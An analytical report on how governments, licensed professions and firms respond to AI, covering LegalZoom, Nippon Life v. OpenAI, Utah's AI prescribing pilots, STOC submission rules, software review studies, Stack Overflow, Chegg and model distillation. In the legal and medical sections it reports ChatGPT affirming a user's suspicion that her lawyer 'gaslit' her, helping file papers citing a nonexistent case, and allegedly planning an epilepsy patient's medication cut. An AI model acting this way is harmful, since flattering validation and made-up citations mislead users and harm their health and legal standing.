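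Governments once decided what printers could publish, and England required a licence before printing until 1695. Nothing in the digital disruption of music, newspapers or books resembles a government deciding when a company may release a product. The nearest modern precedent comes from television. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission ordered makers of digital receivers to obey a "broadcast flag", a signal that limited copying, and then approved individual recording technologies for use with flagged programmes. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2005, before it took effect, because Congress had given the commission no power over what a receiver did with a broadcast after it arrived. Librarians and consumer groups had time to bring that case because the commission announced its rule long before the deadline, whereas a confidential letter that takes effect the same day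 leaves no time for a challenge beforehand.

### Old powers in Washington, principles in London

The US Federal Trade Commission is also using an old power, but has had to stretch it much less. Since 1938 it has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. That phrase is broad enough that the agency doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a particular kind of device. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

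But a deception case requires a misleading claim, so the agency can most easily pursue companies that have made specific promises about safety. Other companies may respond by promising less.

Britain has mostly waited to legislate on AI. The Labour government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, and in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead put international agreement first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

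This is delay, but it has a respectable precedent in copyright. Two international treaties of 1996 required countries to protect copy-control technology by law, and Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to carry them out less than two years later. The treaties set only general requirements, and the industries settled the details in Washington. A Manchester Compact could likewise get Britain to a bill sooner, but the companies that would have to obey the bill will still want to help write it.

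### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments could easily change how it develops, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The case for waiting to regulate AI draws on rules that failed or had unintended effects. The Audio Home Recording Act put royalties and copy controls on digital tape machines, which few people bought, but did not cover the personal computer, which mattered more. The ban on breaking copy protection hindered people who wanted to repair tractors. Europe set deadlines for high-risk AI systems before anyone had written the standards. A bad rule can also last as long as a bad practice, as the two-cent royalty on piano rolls did.

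The case against waiting is that some choices are very hard to reverse. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. No later law can recall every copy. Delay can also strengthen the companies that a government eventually wants to regulate. News payment laws came after Google and Meta had grown large enough to drop news rather than pay for it. When the EU made large online services liable for users' uploads in 2019, Litman warned that the biggest platforms could afford to comply but smaller competitors might not be able to.

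How long regulators wait should therefore depend on whether a mistake can be undone. Europe can still impose its requirements on hiring software in December 2027, although people whom a faulty system rejects before then will have lost a chance at a job. Later requirements could not undo the harm if a freely downloadable model had already helped someone build a weapon.

Regulators can also choose rules that depend less on predicting the next product. A duty to report serious incidents is useful whether the danger turns out to be hacking or something nobody has thought of, and the reports make later rules better informed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes two such bills in Congress. One would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems, and the other would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious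 incidents reported to it. Another option is to begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence comes in, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions.

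## Are professions repeating the pattern?

Licensed professions have stronger protection from competitors than record labels ever had. A licensing rule keeps unlicensed competitors out of the work, however good they are, so Utah could let software prescribe drugs only by relaxing a rule that reserves prescribing for licensed people. Copyright stops others from copying a particular recording, but it does not stop Suno from selling new songs that compete with it, provided Suno broke no law in making them. Universities kept control of degrees when free online courses arrived, but they also had less protection than licensed professions, because employers may hire people without degrees.

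### Who may do the work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied professions by asking what work they do and who else wants to do it. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he called "the link between a profession and its work" jurisdiction (quoted in Carrigan, 2023). A profession's jurisdiction is its recognised claim, often backed by law, to be the only one allowed to do certain work.

Abbott divided professional work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. The reasoning protects a profession best. Once a given diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, outsiders can take over the work. Professions defend their claims to work in law, public opinion and the workplace, and a claim can hold in one while failing in another.

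Legislatures grant licences and can change what those licences cover. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and that in 1851 Indiana gave it to every voter. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced legal forms. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software.

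A licence is also required only for work done for somebody else. People may represent themselves in court or decide what to put on their own skin, and they can ask a chatbot for help with either.

### LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar

LegalZoom sells wills, company papers and other legal documents online. Customers answer questions, and the company's software puts their answers into a template. The North Carolina State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, cleared the company to operate in 2003 but began fighting it in 2008, according to the ABA Journal.

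The State Bar sent LegalZoom a cease-and-desist letter, which the company essentially ignored. In 2010, the State Bar refused to register LegalZoom's prepaid legal plans. Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom fought the North Carolina bar and LegalZoom won* recounts that the company then sued, asking a court to declare its service lawful. The State Bar replied that LegalZoom was practising law without a licence.

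Four years of litigation did not settle the question, and legislators pressed the two sides to compromise. The State Bar's legal position became riskier in February 2015, when the US Supreme Court held that a North Carolina board run mostly by practising dentists could face antitrust claims for driving out cheaper teeth-whiteners. LegalZoom sued the State Bar under federal antitrust law the same year.

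They settled in October 2015. Under the consent judgment, North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (2015), LegalZoom's software did not count as practising law as long as the company met several conditions:

- Customers could see the template or the finished document before paying.
- A North Carolina lawyer had reviewed every template.
- LegalZoom told customers that its forms did not replace a lawyer's advice.
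- It did not disclaim liability or make customers bring disputes in another state.

The conditions would last two years at most, and both sides promised to lobby for a bill that would make the arrangement permanent. The state Senate had already passed the bill 40 to 3, but it had stalled in the House.

Property lawyers opposed it. *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action* (Rawlings, 2016) quotes their representative, Scott Schaaf, who doubted that customers would understand the documents they previewed or could hold the reviewing lawyer responsible for a mistake. He also said LegalZoom would take everyday work from small-town lawyers. Mark Merritt, the State Bar's president-elect, answered that many people could not afford a lawyer or find one nearby, and that lawyers should not be seen to block technology that helped these people.

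The bill became law on 30 June 2016. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers* (2016) keeps the settlement's conditions and requires companies to have a complaints process. Companies must also register with the State Bar, which "may not refuse registration" and may charge no more than $100.

The cycle took eight years, from the first letter to the new law, but LegalZoom came through it far better than Napster did. It could afford a long lawsuit, and it wasn't copying anyone's property. Lawyers kept the job of checking templates, a small part of the work they might have done for the same customers.

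Legislators wrote the exemption around websites like LegalZoom's, much as Congress had written its 1992 home-recording law around digital tape machines. Shortly before the bill passed, the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice sent a letter, *North Carolina HB 436* (2016), suggesting that the exemption be widened to cover similar self-help products. The exemption probably does not cover a chatbot, which writes a new document each time and has no blank template for a lawyer to check.

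### Is ChatGPT practising law?

Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. Detection software makes mistakes, so that figure is approximate, but the share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out.

The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over one such litigant. According to Nippon, a woman who had settled a disability claim asked her lawyer about reopening it, and the lawyer told her that the settlement ruled this out. She gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and it answered yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist.

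Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping the woman abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026) quotes the licensing claim's main allegation, that ChatGPT gives users legal analysis, advice and drafted documents. Kalish thinks Nippon would win easily if an unlicensed friend had done the same.

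OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a tool that widens access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the law requires. This defense is stronger against the claims about interference and abuse of process than against the licensing claim, which depends more on what ChatGPT did than on intent. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its own product. The case was still pending in October 2026.

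The ruling may settle less than people expect. An Illinois law has barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but Nippon sued under an older act aimed at unlicensed individuals. If Nippon loses, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law.

States are meanwhile moving in opposite directions:

| State | Position on AI legal help | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Exempt since 1999, under the law on legal software | A clear statement that the product does not replace a lawyer |
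| Colorado | The lawyers' regulator has promised since September 2025 not to prosecute, in a three-year trial | Disclosures, quality checks by lawyers and no sign of harm; cases involving custody or jail excluded |
| Utah | A court working group proposed an exemption in August 2026 | Warnings about mistakes, confidentiality and the lack of a lawyer |
| New York | A bill would make chatbot operators liable for advice that only licensed people may give | None; a warning would not protect the operator |

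Colorado's promise binds only the regulator, so it would probably not have prevented a private lawsuit like Nippon's. IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a guide for states that want to copy Colorado, argues that such a policy can keep up with AI better than formal rules that take years to change. But in 2026 Colorado's legislature also passed a bill limiting payments of legal fees to nonlawyers, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update May 2026*.

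New York's bill covers many professions. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the bill would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that would break licensing law if a person gave it, and would let users sue for damages. By July 2026 the bill was in the Senate's Rules Committee. A New York legal-aid specialist told Utah's working group that the bill could shut down two of his organisation's tools, one of which helps tenants recover their deposits.

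### Utah's unused door for legal AI

Utah's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" in August 2020, where companies could test legal services that would otherwise break the rules. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports 76,216 services by January 2024. Customers had made 14 complaints, about one for every 5,400 services, and nine of them alleged harm.

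These numbers provide little evidence about AI working alone. Lawyers, their staff, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about four-fifths of the services. The court approved one company that planned to use lawyers very little or not at all, but the company withdrew before serving anyone. Customers may also fail to notice bad legal work, and nobody keeps comparable figures for ordinary law firms.

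The working group's draft in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) concludes that the sandbox came too early. When capable AI arrived, consumers got it directly from companies that had not asked any court for permission. A regulator can offer companies a way to enter the market with approval, but they have little reason to use it if they lose nothing by entering without it.

### AI that prescribes

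Utah's prescribing pilots work because a prescription is harder to bypass than a lawyer. Anyone can take a letter written by ChatGPT to court, but a pharmacist will not dispense a prescription drug based on ChatGPT's recommendation, so an AI company that wants to prescribe needs the state's agreement.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes. According to the working group's draft, five people run the office, and it has supervised only three companies since May 2024.

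One company's AI may already renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Doctors check its work less closely as the number of patients grows:

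| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The early stages can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That limit may be low enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

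A general chatbot is not limited to a short list. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her anti-seizure medicine.

### Limits on AI therapists

Several states have been much stricter about mental health care. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, though therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them, and requires them to tell users that they are not human. The law firm Dechert lists a similar restriction in Tennessee.

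Pennsylvania used its existing licensing law to sue Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists. In *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Ruttenberg (2026) urges other states to do the same.

There is a reasonable case for regulating AI more strictly in therapy than in acne treatment. A doctor can check an acne prescription against the patient's answers and photographs in a minute. A therapist would have to read weeks of conversation to judge a therapy chatbot, and by then it might have encouraged a suicidal user. But an outright ban also stops anyone in the state from testing under supervision whether a better system could help people who cannot get a therapist.

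### Mathematicians have no licence

Anyone may prove a theorem, and because software can check a proof line by line, an outsider's proof can win acceptance without an established mathematician vouching for it. Abbott, quoted in *Metrics and comparison in a generative AI-infused university* (Carrigan, 2023), argued that when results are too easy to measure, a profession loses control and competitors can more easily prove that their work is better.

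Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists do control which papers get attention and who gets hired. STOC is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, a field in which a conference paper counts for about as much as a journal article does elsewhere. Its committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026) sets out experimental rules:

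- Authors may submit no more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026. Limiting submissions per author cannot hold down the total if many more people can now write a plausible paper. Making authors' names public may help more, since a careless submission can now embarrass its author.

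Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a separate group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A published proof used to be good evidence that its author could do mathematics, but now a committee has to check the proof and the author's ability separately.

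The proposal would reduce the reward for producing papers in bulk. Papers from before July 2026 would still count without limit, so the proposal would also favour people who had published many by then over those who had published few, such as a student who started a doctorate in 2025.

Younger mathematicians were already worried about their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

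The survey measures expectations, and anxious people may have been more likely to reply. Academic jobs depend on teaching and university budgets as well as research. Still, 70% is a high figure for such a short period. Like the session musicians whose union sued record labels over AI licences, these researchers may bear much of the harm from arrangements that more powerful people make.

### Three professions compared

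| | Law | Medicine | Mathematics and theoretical computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | The State Bar fought LegalZoom; an insurer is suing OpenAI | A family and a state are suing chatbot companies | No licensing law to sue under |
| Delay | New York's bill would keep chatbots out of licensed work | Illinois bans AI therapy | Limits on how many papers a conference or hiring committee considers |
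| Accommodation | Exemptions in Texas and North Carolina; Colorado's promise not to prosecute | Utah's prescribing pilots | STOC allows authors and reviewers to use AI |

Record labels brought their own lawsuits, but organised professions have mostly left it to others to sue AI companies. One Illinois law firm did sue DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", but a judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. A lawyer cannot point to a copied recording as a label can, and so has to find a client who would otherwise have paid.

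Mathematicians and computer scientists had no legal protection, and they accommodated AI fastest. STOC changed its rules for its next conference, while North Carolina took eight years to reach an agreement with LegalZoom. That difference fits the idea that licences mainly let professions delay adapting. But AI also improved at mathematics extremely quickly, and a conference committee can change its rules without a legislature's approval, so the lack of a licence may not be the main reason these fields moved faster.

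### Do the rules protect the public or incomes?

The argument for licensing is that clients often cannot tell good advice from bad until it is too late. An Illinois court said in 1841 that the state's licensing act protected people against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Gonzalez (2026), the sponsor of New York's bill, applies the same reasoning to software in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. A person who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill commits a crime, and Gonzalez wants people to be able to claim damages when a chatbot does the same.

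Critics reply that the rules also keep prices high. The Federal Trade Commission's staff and the Justice Department made this argument to North Carolina in 2016. They wanted "the practice of law" to mean only work that needs specialised legal skill and involves a client's trust, and they pointed out that many people on low and middle incomes could not afford a lawyer. Those people often have to choose between imperfect software and no help.

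How the rules are enforced gives the critics some support. The Utah draft cites research showing that lawyers report unlicensed practice more often than consumers do. It also notes that tax software applies the law to a customer's own facts, which some states' definitions of legal practice would forbid, yet nobody tries to shut it down. Lawyers' complaints don't prove selfishness, though, because a lawyer may spot a badly drafted will decades before the family does.

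Some of the profession's recent decisions are hard to explain by income alone. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the AI committee backed the chatbot bill but objected that the bill covered too many occupations, including interior design. The committee wanted legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights were most directly at stake.

In October the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tell lawyers not to charge clients for the hours AI saves, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and now finishes a ten-hour job in two would bill $800 instead of $4,000. This costs lawyers money, but it is weaker evidence of public spirit than it looks, because charging for hours nobody worked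 was already improper.

Both motives are present, and Schaaf voiced both in the same interview. A rule's design is a better guide than its supporters' motives. A rule meant to protect patients or clients should give a safe competitor a way to earn permission. Utah's prescribing pilot does that by loosening supervision as the AI builds a record. New York's bill, as Perkins Coie describes it, would hold the operator of a careful tool for tenants liable on the same terms as the operator of an AI posing as a doctor, even if the tenants' tool had a good record.

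## Are firms repeating the pattern?

Most firms have no licensing law to keep competitors out, so they can't hold off AI for eight years as North Carolina's lawyers held off LegalZoom. Clark Gilbert's research on newspapers found that fear of losing revenue overcomes resource rigidity, the failure to change what a firm invests in, but worsens routine rigidity, the failure to change how it works. This suggests that threatened firms will spend on AI quickly but keep working much as before.

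Software companies are the best place to check this, because their tools record who wrote, reviewed and released each piece of code.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

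He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on the use of AI tools. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
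| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output did double in the tenth month. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its old level as they used it more. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so it is unclear whether AI caused it.

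The pieces of work got larger, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller ones. Extra days of work explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is harder to rule out that the most productive people chose to use AI most. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, which would happen if AI helped a great deal or if busy people used it more. Two stricter calculations put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

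The company merged about three times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Reviewers coped partly by approving more changes without comment, and the company gave much of the checking to software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but the reversal rate would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years.

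The spending fits Gilbert's prediction, but the company changed its review process within months, faster than the newspapers changed theirs. However, the company is a favourable case, because its managers were enthusiastic about AI and nothing in the study suggests they feared for its survival. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

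### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code reaches anyone. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on which AI tools each developer used. They matched each new user of a tool with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing new users with apparent non-users in the same week would have been less reliable, because many of the latter were probably using AI privately.

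The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits thus shrinks to 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, a simplification made here, the output of a stage is

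*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*X* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort applied to it. Both start at 1, so *Y* does too. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, *Y* rises only to 1.24. An unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* only to 1.26. With *X* at 2.8, doubling human effort would raise *Y* to 2.27.

A release can also contain more than it used to, and many teams publish on a fixed schedule, so a count of releases may understate the gain. App stores provide separate evidence: in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study mostly leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is the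 kind He's company makes.

Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. People annoyed by the increase may have been more likely to respond.

Neither study can settle whether human review is a necessary limit or a habit. If only people can judge whether a change is safe, a firm is sensible to keep them in charge, and output will rise slowly until the firm finds more reviewers or better tools. If software can judge safety equally well, the delay is routine rigidity. The rate of reversals at He's company stayed flat, which offers some support for the second view, but security flaws and tangled code can take years to cause problems.

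### How many firms have redesigned their work?

Outside software, the evidence comes mainly from asking managers. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). About 37% said their organisations used AI with little or no change to existing processes, 30% were redesigning key processes, and 34% said they had begun a deeper transformation. Yet 84% had not redesigned jobs around what AI can do.

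Those answers are hard to reconcile unless many leaders count a modest change as a redesign. An earlier survey by McKinsey, another consultancy, asked a stricter question in July 2024. Only 21% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned even some workflows. Because the questions differed, the gap between the two results doesn't measure progress. Both consultancies sell advice on redesigning work, and both surveys predate much of the improvement in AI agents.

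Still, the surveys fit Gilbert's prediction better than the software company does. Many firms buy AI, but far fewer change people's jobs to suit it.

### Stack Overflow

For some firms the threat is more direct, because people can get what they sell from a chatbot for free. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, its moderators banned answers written with it. The answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and people could post them faster than volunteers could check them. He's company later had the same problem with code.

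The ban protected the archive but could not stop programmers from taking their questions to ChatGPT. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The site had already been losing questions for years, and many users blamed its unfriendly treatment of newcomers, so AI sped up an existing decline.

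In its busiest months Stack Overflow had received more than 200,000 new questions. In December 2025 it received fewer than 4,000.

The company licensed its archive to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI that May, much as news publishers did. Some contributors tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, and moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The contributors had little legal basis to complain, because they had posted under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work with credit. The money went to someone else, as it did for the session musicians on recordings licensed to Suno.

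Stack Overflow's business has survived the decline of its website. It also sells companies a private version of the site for their staff, and press reports in January 2026 put its revenue at about $115 million a year. It still surveys programmers, and its 2026 survey, which He and colleagues cite, found that over 70% of respondents used AI daily. The licences are the less secure part of the business because Stack Overflow, unlike a newspaper, now adds little new material to sell. With few new questions, its archive will contain little about programming languages that appear after 2025.

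### Chegg

Chegg, which sold students subscriptions to homework answers, responded to AI quickly. In April 2023 it announced CheggMate, a study assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4. This did not help much, because CheggMate still sold what students could already get free from ChatGPT.

In February 2025 Chegg sued Google under antitrust law over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026), Chegg accused Google of scraping its educational material and using it to produce answers that kept people from visiting its site. Chegg argued that Google used its power over search to make websites supply material for AI answers, since a site that refused risked disappearing from the results.

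Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Chegg's case against Google on 30 September 2026, together with a similar one by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, quotes the central point of the ruling, that Chegg expected Google to send it visitors, "but an expectation is not an agreement." Mehta sympathized with the publishers but thought Congress or regulators should address their problem. Chegg can appeal, and the ruling does not decide whether Google infringed copyright (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

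French newspapers had made much the same complaint about Google and won, because a competition authority ordered it to keep showing their articles while Google negotiated with them. Chegg had no such order, and although Mehta had himself ruled in 2024 that Google broke antitrust law to protect its position in search, that ruling did not give Chegg a right to payment.

Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, 40% less than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). At that pace, its annual revenue would be about $186 million, compared with $767 million in 2022. Revenue from its academic services halved.

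The company has turned to teaching job skills, mainly through employers. Chegg (2025) called this an "inflection point" and said AI was helping the business. A year later, revenue from skills training had fallen by 6%. Its share of Chegg's total rose from 23% to 35% only because the homework business was shrinking much faster. Chegg has reduced its losses and had $43.6 million in cash and investments at the end of September, so it has some time left, but it has not yet found its equivalent of Schibsted's classified website.

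### When AI developers object to copying

AI developers now have a valuable product that competitors can copy by distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the stronger model also shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn to imitate that too. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

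In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from American models on an "industrial scale" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies had allegedly been doing this since at least late 2024, to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They allegedly hid behind networks of intermediaries and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The record labels had a similar experience after Napster, when each service they closed was replaced by one that was harder to reach.

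Chinese officials reportedly replied, in talks with the United States in July, that distillation is a standard technique. The agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful in research, and object to the scale and the evasion. They also say it is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The number of tokens doesn't show which account is right. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny fraction, but a small set of very good answers can improve a model far more than the size of the set suggests.

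Like the labels, the developers object when someone uses their work without permission to build a competitor. They can answer that their complaint is about access. Judge Alsup drew a similar line when he let Anthropic train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones. The complaint about access covers the proxies and the false identities, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict how honest, paying customers use model output to develop competitors. Here the developers want the same protection that thriller writers want from them, while the thriller writers are told that learning from a work is not copying it. In the same month as the accusation, the Trump administration sided with OpenAI against *The New York Times*.

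The developers' legal position is much weaker than the labels' was. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so a chatbot's answers probably aren't copyrighted. The developers have to rely on technical barriers, the government's help, and contracts, which bind only those who agreed to them and carry no statutory damages.

They have also begun to withhold part of the product. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A month later it introduced a tool that let customers distil its large models, but only into smaller OpenAI models that they could use only through OpenAI. In 2001 the record labels had sold music on similar terms, as downloads that played only inside pressplay and MusicNet.
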